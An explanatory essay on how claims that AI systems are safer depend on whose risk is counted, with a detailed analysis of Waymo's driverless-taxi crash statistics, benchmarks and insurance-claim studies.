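# Whose risk counts when an AI system is reported to be safer

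## What a claim of greater safety has to specify

Companies, armies and research laboratories often report that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safer than what it replaces, such as a human driver, an older way of choosing targets or an earlier chatbot. These reports usually compare how much of some kind of harm a group of people suffers with and without the system. The same system can reduce the danger to one group and increase it for another, so readers need to know which people were counted to interpret the result. Economists who weigh the costs and benefits of public projects have argued about this problem since the 1980s, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

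This section uses claims from three fields as examples. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The other two claims are invented but ordinary. An army announces that software for selecting targets has made its operations safer, and a laboratory announces that its new chatbot is safer than the last one.

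Each of these claims could be true for some people and false for others. Injury crashes could fall by 82% overall even if they rose among cyclists, who make up a small part of the total. Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also show falls, but readers couldn't have worked that out from the overall figure. The army's claim may hold for soldiers, who no longer have to approach a building to find out who is in it, but not for the family inside if officers now order strikes on weaker evidence. The laboratory may have made its chatbot safer for users by training it to answer people in distress with more care, while the same chatbot may also help fraudsters write better letters.

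### The parts of a safety statistic

Anyone who produces a safety statistic makes at least five choices. The *party* is a group of people whose chance of harm the system changes, such as passengers, pedestrians, soldiers or users. The *counted event* is the occurrence the analyst adds up, such as a crash in which an airbag opens. *Exposure* is the quantity the analyst divides the number of events by, such as miles, conversations or strikes. The *baseline* is what the system is compared with, perhaps the average human driver or the previous model. The *rule for adding up* combines results for several parties, or several kinds of harm, into one number.

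Whether buses are safer than cars depends on whose risk is counted and how exposure is measured. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, compiled American figures for 2008 to 2017. Car occupants died at a rate of 0.28 per 100 million person-miles and bus occupants at 0.015, which makes the bus nearly nineteen times safer to ride in. Buses were more dangerous to people outside the vehicle, killing 1.6 of them per 100 million vehicle-miles, against 0.8 for cars. Per 100 million vehicle-hours, however, buses killed fewer people outside the vehicle than cars did, 17.8 against 20.9, because buses are slower. Dividing the same deaths by passenger-miles would also favour the bus, because it carries more people. Someone choosing how to travel needs the occupant rate, while the rate per vehicle-mile is more useful to a cyclist whom buses overtake every morning.

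Exposure is also easy to inflate. Goodall points out that an operator could improve a rate per person-mile by putting extra riders in the back seat, a rate per mile by driving on empty freeways, and a rate per hour by leaving vehicles idling in parking lots. The paper recommends using both vehicle-miles and vehicle-hours, since few tricks improve both rates.

Whether a system counts as safer can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In the large driving study that Goodall uses, drivers as a whole had 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles, including very minor ones, while drivers who were sober, rested, attentive and cautious had 1,347. An automated car with 1,616 crashes over the same distance would have 20% fewer than the average driver and 20% more than the careful one.

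A claim of greater safety has to specify which events it counts as harm, because even the industry's own standards define harm differently. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares their definitions. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, restricts harm to physical injury to persons. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, also includes injury to animals and damage to property and the environment. It leaves the meaning of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case, the structured argument that a given system is safe enough. There is even less agreement outside the standards. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) reports that manufacturers generally publish crash rates using their own metrics. Without shared definitions of crashes and exposure, nobody can compare those rates with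 anything else.

Risk analysis usually combines possible harms by multiplying the size of each bad outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) reproduces an example from a Google patent, in which an automated car behind a truck could move left to get a better view of the traffic light. A collision with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing what the camera can see from its present position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, for a penalty of 1. The numbers are only illustrative, but once the penalties are added together, the software can accept a little more danger to the pedestrian in return for a little less danger to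 the passenger, and the total will not show that risk has shifted from one to the other.

A difference in risk can be expressed as an *absolute* reduction, which is the old rate minus the new one, or as a *relative* reduction, which is that difference divided by the old rate. In Goodall's figures for 2008 to 2017, car occupants died at a rate of 0.28 per 100 million person-miles and motorcyclists at 20.27. A system that halved the rate for car occupants would prevent 0.14 deaths over that distance, but if it also raised the rate for motorcyclists by 1%, it would add 0.20 deaths over the same distance. Because motorcyclists travel far fewer miles in total than car occupants, the system could still reduce deaths nationwide. Readers can't work out the net effect from percentages alone; they also need the starting rates and the distances travelled.

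### Standing, or whose harm goes into the sum

In cost-benefit analysis, economists add up the gains and losses from a policy, normally in money. *Efficient or Fair?*, a study of flood protection on the Rhine, states the rule that a policy passes if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Someone has to decide whose benefits and costs to count. In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) complained that analysts had paid too little attention to this decision. They borrowed the term *standing* from law, where a person needs standing to bring a suit. A person has standing in an evaluation if it counts that person's gains and losses.

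Their hard cases were foreigners, people in the country illegally, fetuses and criminals. They also distinguished several ways of having standing, and the differences matter for AI. People may take part in the decision, analysts may count their preferences (or their welfare, if they can't express preferences), or others they did not choose may represent them. A passenger in a driverless taxi takes part at least by ordering the ride. A pedestrian typically has standing only in the weaker sense that somebody records injuries to pedestrians. A civilian in a war zone may have no representative except a legal adviser in the army that is firing.

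Economists haven't agreed on how to settle such cases. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to settle them using the value assumptions that underlie the method. Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, replied that the question of standing is no different from the question of rights. On Zerbe's view the pedestrian is an easy case, because the law already protects people from being run over. The foreign civilian is harder, because the choice of which country's law to consult is part of the dispute. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, concedes that practice is more complicated than the textbook phrase that an analysis adds up effects "to whomsoever they accrue". Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, observe that most government agencies give their analysts only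 permissive or vague instructions on standing. Under their own framework, an analyst asks where the boundary of the jurisdiction runs, who inside it has standing, and which of those people's preferences count.

Leaving a party out may look like a way of avoiding a judgement about its importance. Arithmetically it is a very strong judgement. Write *D* for the change in expected harm to a party and *w* for the weight that the analyst gives to that party's harm. With three parties, the overall change is

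*w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + *w*₃*D*₃

A plain count of lives sets every weight to 1. An analyst who leaves out the third party in effect sets *w*₃ to zero, so the published result would not change even if harm to that party rose a hundredfold.

An analyst who omits a group often does so because they believe that *D*₃ is zero, meaning that the system makes no difference to those people, and rarely because they consider the group worthless. That belief can be a good reason for the omission, but it is a factual claim and needs evidence. A reader can't tell from the published number alone whether the analyst checked the group and found no change, assumed there was none, or never considered the group.

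### Who is exposed, who benefits, who decides

A tool for finding forgotten groups comes from two philosophers of risk, Hermansson and Hansson, who proposed a three-party model in 2007. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply it to nuclear power and set it out in full. The model has three roles: the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it, and the people who make the decision. Seven questions then connect the roles. In slightly shortened form they run:

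1. How much do the exposed people themselves gain from the exposure?
2. Are the risks and benefits fairly distributed?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make the distribution less unfair?
4. How far do those who run the risk decide on it?
5. Can they get all the relevant information about it?
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
7. Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure?

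The roles can overlap. A taxi passenger is both exposed and a beneficiary, and a person who drives alone for pleasure fills all three roles. Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), which presents a later version of the method, makes the search for troubling combinations a separate step. Two of them stand out in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to a type of blockchain network. In one, a person decides and benefits without a matching share of the exposure, which encourages risk-taking. In the other, a person is exposed but has neither a benefit nor a say.

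This section uses the model only to list the parties before anyone starts counting, not to judge what is fair. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand note that the model's questions are open to revision and that what counts as fair depends on one's moral theory. The table applies the roles to the three fields.

| Role | Driverless taxi | Targeting system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, and likely to benefit | Passengers | The army's own soldiers | Users |
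| Exposed, with little benefit or say | Pedestrians, cyclists, people in other vehicles, emergency crews and those waiting for them | Civilians near a target, civilians mistaken for fighters | People whom a user harms with the chatbot's help, workers who label harmful content |
| Benefits with little exposure | Operator and its investors | Government and senior command | Laboratory and its investors |
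| Decides | Operator, regulator | Commanders, defence ministry | Laboratory, businesses that build on the model |

Some entries are debatable. Pedestrians do benefit if the taxis replace worse drivers, and the workers who label content earn a wage. Enemy fighters are not listed, although they are certainly exposed to risk. An army that leaves them out has decided that their risk does not count, and most armies would defend that decision. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends a sensible precaution for such cases. Developers document the benefits to each group of beneficiaries in one matrix and the remaining risks to each risk-bearing group in another before using both to argue about justice.

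The parties in the second row are the ones that analysts most easily miss, for reasons that differ from case to case. People in other vehicles tend to disappear into a total for all road users. Goodall's 2016 paper describes another patent, in which an automated car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To keep the combined danger as low as possible it would move towards the small car, since a crash with that would be less severe. Over millions of miles the drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and nobody would have asked either of them. (Such a change is a *risk transfer*, for which a later section gives a test.)

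Even a carefully calculated crash rate leaves out much of the effect on emergency crews, because what happens to them is often not a crash. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman and Widen, surveys incidents that include at least 55 reports from San Francisco's emergency services of driverless taxis interfering with their work, a number that later grew to 74. None of these incidents definitively led to an injury. But a taxi that stops because it can't handle a situation reduces its own chance of a collision, and if it stops in front of a fire engine, it increases the danger to anyone in the burning house. The paper also mentions people who give up buses and trains for driverless taxis. The average human driver is the wrong baseline for them, because buses and trains are much safer than cars.

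If a targeting system wrongly identifies a civilian as a fighter, and the officers who review the strike rely on the same identification, they will record the dead civilian as a fighter. The error then raises the system's apparent accuracy and adds nothing to the count of civilian harm. Finding such people requires sources independent of the system, such as relatives, hospitals or investigators on the ground.

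The natural unit of study for a chatbot is the conversation, which leaves out people harmed outside it, such as the victims of a fraudster who uses the chatbot. A laboratory can count harmful answers per thousand exchanges, but one harmful answer may reach no victims or ten thousand. Studying conversations also leaves out the workers who label harmful content, because their exposure comes before the product exists. Laboratories need examples of abusive and violent text to train the filters that protect users, and these workers have to read them. A stricter filter could therefore make users safer while harming the workers who helped train it.

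### A thousand fewer deaths and a hundred more

Goodall's 2021 paper gives what is now a standard example. Suppose automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but Goodall says this may still be unacceptable.

Calculating the percentage change for each group requires starting figures, which the example doesn't give, so assume 10,000 occupant deaths and 1,000 pedestrian deaths a year beforehand. Occupant deaths then fall by 10%, pedestrian deaths rise by 10%, and total deaths fall from 11,000 to 10,100, or by about 8%. A health minister who wants to know whether fewer people will die can use the net figure. For someone deciding whether to ride in such a car, the relevant figure is the 10% fall in occupant deaths. For someone who walks to work and never rides in one, it is the 10% rise in pedestrian deaths, and the headline "8% fewer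 deaths" would be a false description of their own risk.

The net figure still has some merit, because most people are occupants on some days and pedestrians on others, and a person with an average mixture of the two is safer overall. This defence weakens as the two groups overlap less. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where affluent robotaxi riders face no risk of death, while the risk those vehicles pose to poorer pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall substantially, but Koopman asks "Better for whom?", since the riders benefit while the pedestrians face more danger.

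Koopman considers counting each pedestrian death as two or three occupant deaths, but rejects any such weighting because a single total still lets one group's gains outweigh another's losses. In Goodall's example, the weighted change in deaths is −1,000 + 200 = −800 if pedestrians count double, and −700 if they count triple. The total shows a net increase only if one pedestrian counts for more than ten occupants, which hardly anybody believes. So anyone who shares Goodall's hesitation is probably applying a separate condition, that no group should end up worse off than before, rather than reweighting lives. A net figure can't show whether a system meets that condition. Koopman and Widen (2024) quote the example to make this point in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They accept *positive risk balance*, the requirement that automated vehicles cause no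 more total harm than human driving, as necessary but not sufficient.

### Why a partial measure can be honest

When a report gives a figure for only one party, the data for the others often don't exist, or not yet, so the omission doesn't by itself show that the publisher is hiding them. Waymo says it selects outcomes that analysts can identify both in its own records and in those of human drivers, for whom police reports are the most widespread and reliable source. The law also affects which data exist, because American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report any crash with an alleged injury or an opened airbag. The blocked fire engines in San Francisco are on record because the city's emergency services reported them.

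Rare events take the longest to measure, so it is harder to show that a system is safer for a small group of people. Goodall calculates that 222,400 miles without any crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated vehicle crashes no more often than a careful human. The calculation amounts to dividing three by the crash rate. For deaths of people outside the car, at the 0.8 per 100 million vehicle-miles in Goodall's table, the same calculation requires about 375 million miles without a death. A company that has driven ten million miles can therefore draw solid conclusions about crashes but almost none about pedestrian deaths, even if it cares more about the pedestrians. Armies have a similar imbalance, since they generally know exactly how many of their own soldiers have died but have much poorer records of other people's deaths.

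Whose risk a study counts can depend on who pays for it. *Standing and Perspective in CBA*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes a firm's appraisal for its investors from a social analysis that covers everyone affected. The investor appraisal is legitimate, since investors are entitled to know what crashes will cost them, but it has no reason to include a delayed ambulance unless the delay leads to a lawsuit. Health economists keep the two kinds of study apart by expecting each study to state its *perspective*, meaning whose costs and benefits it counts. A figure from an investor appraisal becomes misleading when it appears in a press release about safer streets, because readers will assume it covers everyone on them.

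## Choosing the event to count: crashes of driverless taxis

Waymo publishes its crash record on a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub. The release with data through June 2026 covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The figure of 82% fewer injury crashes comes from this page, where Waymo also compares other kinds of crash with the human average.

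The size of the improvement depends on which crashes are counted. The fall is larger, at 95%, for crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody. It is smaller among all police-recorded crashes, most of which cause only property damage. Jang (2026) recounts in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that Kusano and colleagues, who are Waymo researchers, estimated this smaller fall at 55% over the first 7.1 million miles, when injury crashes were down by 80%.

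The choice of event also affects which people the statistic can include. Hitting a pedestrian rarely sets off the car's airbags, so a count of airbag crashes leaves out nearly all the pedestrians who are hit. A count of insurance claims includes people only if somebody asks the operator to pay.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo's crash data for the comparison come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if any road user reports an injury, as a serious crash if the police report marks somebody as killed or incapacitated, and as an airbag crash if an airbag opens in any of the vehicles. It also checks its own video for airbag openings that might be missing from the form.

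The human benchmark comes from state police records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and leaves out freeways, where Waymo still has too few miles to compare. One of Waymo's two adjustments to the benchmark corrects for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate, in effect dividing it by 0.68. It doesn't adjust the rates for airbag crashes or serious crashes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported.

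The other adjustment is for location, because taxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where everybody crashes more. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and gives the most weight to the human crash rate in the cells where its cars drive most. Waymo (2025) reports in the hub's release notes that this step, introduced in October 2024, raised the human rate by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes.

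Both adjustments are defensible, and both increase Waymo's advantage. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% fall in injury crashes would be about 74%. Without either adjustment, it would be about 66%, assuming the location adjustment still matters as much as it did in 2024. The improvement is large by any of these methods, but its exact size depends heavily on the benchmark.

The human injury crash rate is also the main reason why Waymo can report a 90% fall in San Francisco and only 65% in Los Angeles. The human rate runs from 1.95 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate varies fairly little, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

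The table gives the main results. For the first three rows, Waymo publishes percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the totals follow from those.

| Counted event | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Crash with an airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Crash with any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
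| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury crash, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

### People without a car around them

The published figures show large safety gains for people outside the taxi as well as inside it. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together had 24 injury crashes with Waymo's cars, where the benchmark predicts 201. Chance can't explain differences this large. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% ranges for the reduction are roughly 84 to 97% for pedestrians, 74 to 94% for cyclists and 63 to 92% for motorcyclists. An earlier release of Waymo's hub showed a similar pattern, with 5 pedestrian, 7 cyclist and 6 motorcyclist crashes against benchmarks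 of 66, 46 and 31.

An outside study can't yet confirm the gains for these groups. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. They read the operators' narrative of each crash and counted those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Only one of the 64 involved a pedestrian, one a motorcyclist and three a cyclist. The cyclist rate was 19% above the human one, but the confidence interval ran from 62% below to 269% above, so three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower.

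The study is more useful as a warning about benchmarks, because its human drivers had about 0.05 police-reported crashes with cyclists per million miles, while the hub's 65 expected crashes imply a rate of about 0.24, almost five times as high. At the study's lower human rates, the expected numbers over all 271.3 million miles drop to about 23 crashes with pedestrians, 14 with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists. Waymo's totals would still be lower for all three groups, but the difference for cyclists (9 against 14) could easily be due to chance.

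That comparison is too harsh on Waymo. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people cycle. Their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding towns. Waymo's nine crashes may also include injuries that nobody reported to the police. The hub's benchmark better matches the streets where the taxis drive, so its figure is probably more accurate. Still, a claim about cyclists deserves more caution than one about pedestrians, for whom the gain is clear even on the harsher benchmark.

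### One crash, however many people it hurts

Waymo classes each crash by the worst injury anyone suffered in it, so an injured cyclist counts as much as an injured passenger. The company says it chose this rule because a measure focused on its own occupants could undercount crashes that injure people outside its cars.

A drawback of this rule is that a crash that sprains one wrist counts the same as one that hurts five people. The total also doesn't show who was hurt. This is seldom in doubt in crashes with pedestrians, but when two cars collide it could be the taxi's passenger, the other driver or both. The same problem affects Waymo's most impressive number, the 95% fall in serious crashes. The hub's main page breaks down airbag and injury crashes by type, but not serious ones, so readers can't tell from it how much of that gain went to pedestrians.

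The rule also includes injuries that the taxi did nothing to cause. In one case, a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into the path of a Waymo car. The collision with the car injured nobody, but Waymo decided in 2024 to count it as an injury crash because it would have been recorded as one in the police databases behind the human benchmark.

The hub counts crashed vehicles per mile, which people often confuse with crashes per mile. In Waymo's example, two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles (the *crash-level* rate), but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or 1 per 100 miles (the *vehicle-level* rate). A driverless taxi that travels 100 miles and hits somebody else's car also has a rate of 1 per 100 miles. Comparing that with 0.5 would make the taxi look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although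 each of them also had one crash in 100 miles. The mistake is easy to make with national statistics. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

A *person-level* rate would count injured people per mile. It suits anyone more concerned with people than vehicles, and Waymo accepts that it has merit as a measure of the total burden of crashes. But it can't be calculated from the federal reports, which give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. Waymo also points out that the rate would fall as its fleet grew, even if its driving didn't improve, because more crashes would involve two of its cars, adding miles to the calculation but no extra victims.

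Waymo is less careful about this unit in its publicity. In an announcement on 24 September 2026, it turned its 841 avoided injury crashes into "at least 841 people" who escaped injury, with a footnote assuming at least one injured person per crash. That assumption doesn't guarantee a minimum of 841. If human crashes injured one person each and Waymo's 183 injured two each, the difference would be 658 people. This is unlikely, since many of Waymo's cars are empty, but Waymo would have to rule it out to say "at least". A bigger problem is that about 330 of the 1,024 expected crashes come from the correction for incidents that police never recorded. Counting only reported crashes on the human side, Waymo avoided about 510. Nobody has counted the people, but the real number is probably in the hundreds either way.

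### Crashes without contact and cars without people

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if somebody alleges that the car contributed. A cyclist who swerves around a taxi and hits a kerb would not appear in the comparison. Waymo says police databases don't list untouched vehicles either, so including such crashes on one side only would be unfair. It leaves out crashes involving cars waiting in a legal parking space for the same reason. The blocked fire engines in San Francisco are also missing. These exclusions make the comparison fairer, but they leave harm without contact out of both sides, and a driverless car might cause more or less of that harm than a human driver does.

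Empty taxis make a larger difference. A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has no one inside who can get hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 48%, involved an empty taxi. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with someone in the taxi.

Jang measures the effect across all companies that file federal reports. A language model sorted the crash narratives into the categories the regulator uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. Of the driverless crashes that Jang compares with human ones, 28% injured somebody, against 66% of the human crashes. The share was 14% when the driverless car was empty and 44% when it was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures are shares of crashes, not crash rates, so they don't mean that 42% of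 Waymo's 82% is an artefact.

If the empty cars in Jang's sample had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 56% more injury crashes. By a rough calculation, the same increase would raise Waymo's total on the hub from 183 to about 285, and the fall would be 72% instead of 82%. Waymo responds that airbags open whether or not anybody is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by just as much as injury crashes.

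Empty taxis are a real safety gain for the city as a whole, as Teoh and colleagues accept, because fewer people can get hurt, as long as the taxis don't add traffic. But a passenger gains nothing from the miles a taxi drives before picking them up. Those miles lower the number of passenger injuries per vehicle-mile without making any ride safer, so someone deciding whether to take a taxi would need a rate for occupied miles. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate one because neither Waymo nor any public source separates occupied miles from empty ones.

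The hub doesn't report deaths separately but includes them under "serious injury or worse". Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison to reach statistical significance, though that may soon change. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo has had only about three serious crashes of any kind, so it can't have had more fatal crashes than that unless a case is still waiting for a police report. The difference from six would be statistically significant only if Waymo had none or one. Either way, the numbers are too small to split between passengers and pedestrians.

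### Whose airbag opened

The hub contains two series on airbags that together give some indication of who benefits. One counts crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and it fell by 82%. The other counts only crashes in which the Waymo car's airbag opened, and it fell by 95%. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of crashes in which only another vehicle's airbag opened.

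Waymo doesn't publish this difference, so the figures here are calculated from its rounded rates. For all locations, Waymo's rate is 0.29 − 0.05 = 0.24 per million miles, and the human rate is 1.61 − 1.06 = 0.55. Waymo's rate is 56% lower, a much smaller reduction than either of the published percentages. The results by city are as follows.

| Only another vehicle's airbag opened | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Approximate crashes, Waymo against expected |
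|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.22 | 0.40 | 21 against 37 |
| San Francisco | 0.26 | 0.80 | 21 against 66 |
| Los Angeles | 0.28 | 0.23 | 19 against 15 |
| Austin | 0.19 | 0.37 | 4 against 8 |

Atlanta is missing because Waymo gives no own-vehicle figures for it. The published own-vehicle rates for all locations appear to be the crashes in four cities divided by the miles in five, which would make the human own-vehicle rate a little too low and the remainder too high. The totals for the four cities alone are 65 crashes against 126, a fall of 48%.

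Los Angeles stands out from the other three cities. Waymo's own airbags never opened there in 67.1 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 67 such crashes over the same distance. Crashes that opened only somebody else's airbag were slightly more common than expected, with 19 recorded. This doesn't show that other motorists in Los Angeles are worse off. If the true rate were the same as for human drivers, 19 or more of these crashes would still occur about one time in five, and with four cities, one is quite likely to have a high count by chance.

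The subtraction also understates the gain to other motorists, because it leaves out every crash in which both cars' airbags opened. Human drivers have many of those and Waymo has hardly any. When two human drivers collide, each car is the other's "other vehicle", so overall the other car's airbag opens as often as one's own. In Los Angeles a human driver's own airbag opens 1.00 times per million miles. About 0.20 of that comes from crashes with no other vehicle, based on the hub's figure for all cities, so about 0.80 remains for the other car. Waymo's rate of 0.28 is about 65% lower. By this rough estimate, other motorists in Los Angeles have gained a lot from the taxis, though less than the people riding in them.

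### Rear-end crashes and fault

Much of the remaining harm to other motorists comes from rear-end crashes. These make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, nearly half, but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. They also make up 34 of its 80 airbag crashes. Front airbags respond to frontal impacts, so the airbag that opens is usually in the car behind, which usually isn't the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found only 2 two-vehicle crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front, and 13 in which another car hit the Waymo from behind. Per mile, Waymos had 91% fewer such crashes than human drivers when hitting the car in front and 40% fewer when being hit from behind, though the confidence interval for the 40% figure just includes no change.

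This split changes the meaning of the hub's 48% fall in rear-end injury crashes. The benchmark predicts 169 of these crashes, and in about half of them, or 85, somebody would hit the benchmark driver from behind. If Waymo's 88 crashes divide in the ratio of 13 to 2, somebody hit the Waymo from behind in about 76 of them. That is only 10% fewer than expected, so nearly all of the improvement comes from Waymos running into the vehicle ahead less often. This estimate applies a ratio from 15 crashes to a much larger set, so it could easily be off by a fair amount. But a driver who follows a Waymo in traffic can't assume that the 48% applies to them, let alone the 82%.

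Drivers may run into the back of the taxis because they follow too closely or look at their phones, which no car ahead can do much about, or because the taxis brake in ways they don't expect. To test for the second cause, Jang checked how often the automated car was already stopped when another car hit it. It was stopped in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. Jang concludes that the data don't show that unexpected braking contributes to rear-end crashes. The test isn't very strong, since a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the one behind hits it.

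The hub counts every crash regardless of fault, and Waymo declines to say who caused them, saying that fault is a legal question. Counting every crash is the right choice for measuring risk, because an injury is just as bad whoever caused it. Removing the crashes that other people caused would be fair only if analysts did the same for human drivers, who are also victims of other people's bad driving. Because the figures include crashes that Waymo didn't cause, they are not a count of its mistakes.

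Teoh and colleagues tried to estimate those separately. They judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in 5 of its 64 driverless crashes, and possibly in 5 more. Across all companies, including cars with a safety driver, the automated vehicle was a likely or possible main contributor in 23 of 159 crashes. For crashes with cyclists, the figure was 3 of 5. Five crashes are far too few for a conclusion, but they are a reason to look at cyclist crashes separately once there are more of them.

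Such judgements also depend on who wrote the description, and in the federal reports the operators write the narratives. In 26 of the crashes that Jang examined, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, given only the narratives, classified 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the operators describe the crashes, and used the recorded contact points for the main results. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of narrative to work out which car struck which, though three experienced researchers may be harder to mislead than a language model.

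### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims measure harm in a way that depends less on police reports. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, which are demands that the party responsible for a crash pay for someone else's loss. They compared the rate of claims per mile against Waymo's driverless cars with the rate against human drivers, adjusting the human rate by zip code to match where Waymo drives.

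The first study covered 3.8 million miles, over which Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. With so few miles, zero injury claims rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.8 per million miles. The second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo with a tougher benchmark of recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes as having modern driver-assistance features. Against these cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

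These claims come mainly from people outside the insured car, though passengers can also make them. They normally leave out the driver's own injuries, because people can't claim against their own liability cover. A human driver who hits a tree and breaks an arm, for example, adds nothing to the human total. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because the empty driver's seat gives Waymo less of an advantage than it does on the hub.

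But liability claims count harm to others only when the operator might have to pay for it. A pedestrian who runs into the road against a red light may be badly hurt and have no claim. When a driver hits a taxi from behind, that driver's insurer normally pays, so claims against the operator leave out most of the rear-end crashes that make up so much of Waymo's remaining total. They also leave out people who don't know they can claim or don't want to deal with a large company. The 92% fall in injury claims is larger than the 82% fall in injury crashes, as one would expect if other people cause most of Waymo's crashes, although the two figures come from different periods and benchmarks. An insurer setting a premium should use the 92%, but the crash count is a better guide for a cyclist who wants to know the chance of getting hurt, whoever is to blame.

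### Outside criticism and Waymo's replies

Quartz, summarising a report in the *Los Angeles Times*, lists three complaints about Waymo's record. The cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped, severe crashes are rare, so the totals are small, and most of the data comes from Waymo or studies it took part in.

On the first point, Waymo replies that it restricts the human benchmark to the same counties and types of road. That makes the comparison fair for those places, but doesn't show how the cars would do elsewhere, such as in heavy snow. The match is also approximate, because Waymo compares areas of about half a square mile, not the "identical routes" that Quartz describes. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day either, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

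Waymo answers the objection that its numbers are small by arguing that statistical certainty depends on the size of the difference as well as on the miles driven. A difference as large as three serious crashes against 58 is plainly not luck. The objection is stronger for smaller groups, and Waymo itself raises it about deaths.

The complaint about independence is the hardest to answer completely. Waymo argues that the law requires it to report crashes, that the regulator can investigate gaps, that journals have reviewed its methods, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Outsiders have changed the results. After Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse wrote to the company in 2024, Waymo began to count injuries of unknown severity, which it had left out, and added several crashes to its total. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says in a June update by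 Waymo (2026) that the conclusions are stronger because the results are consistent across cities.

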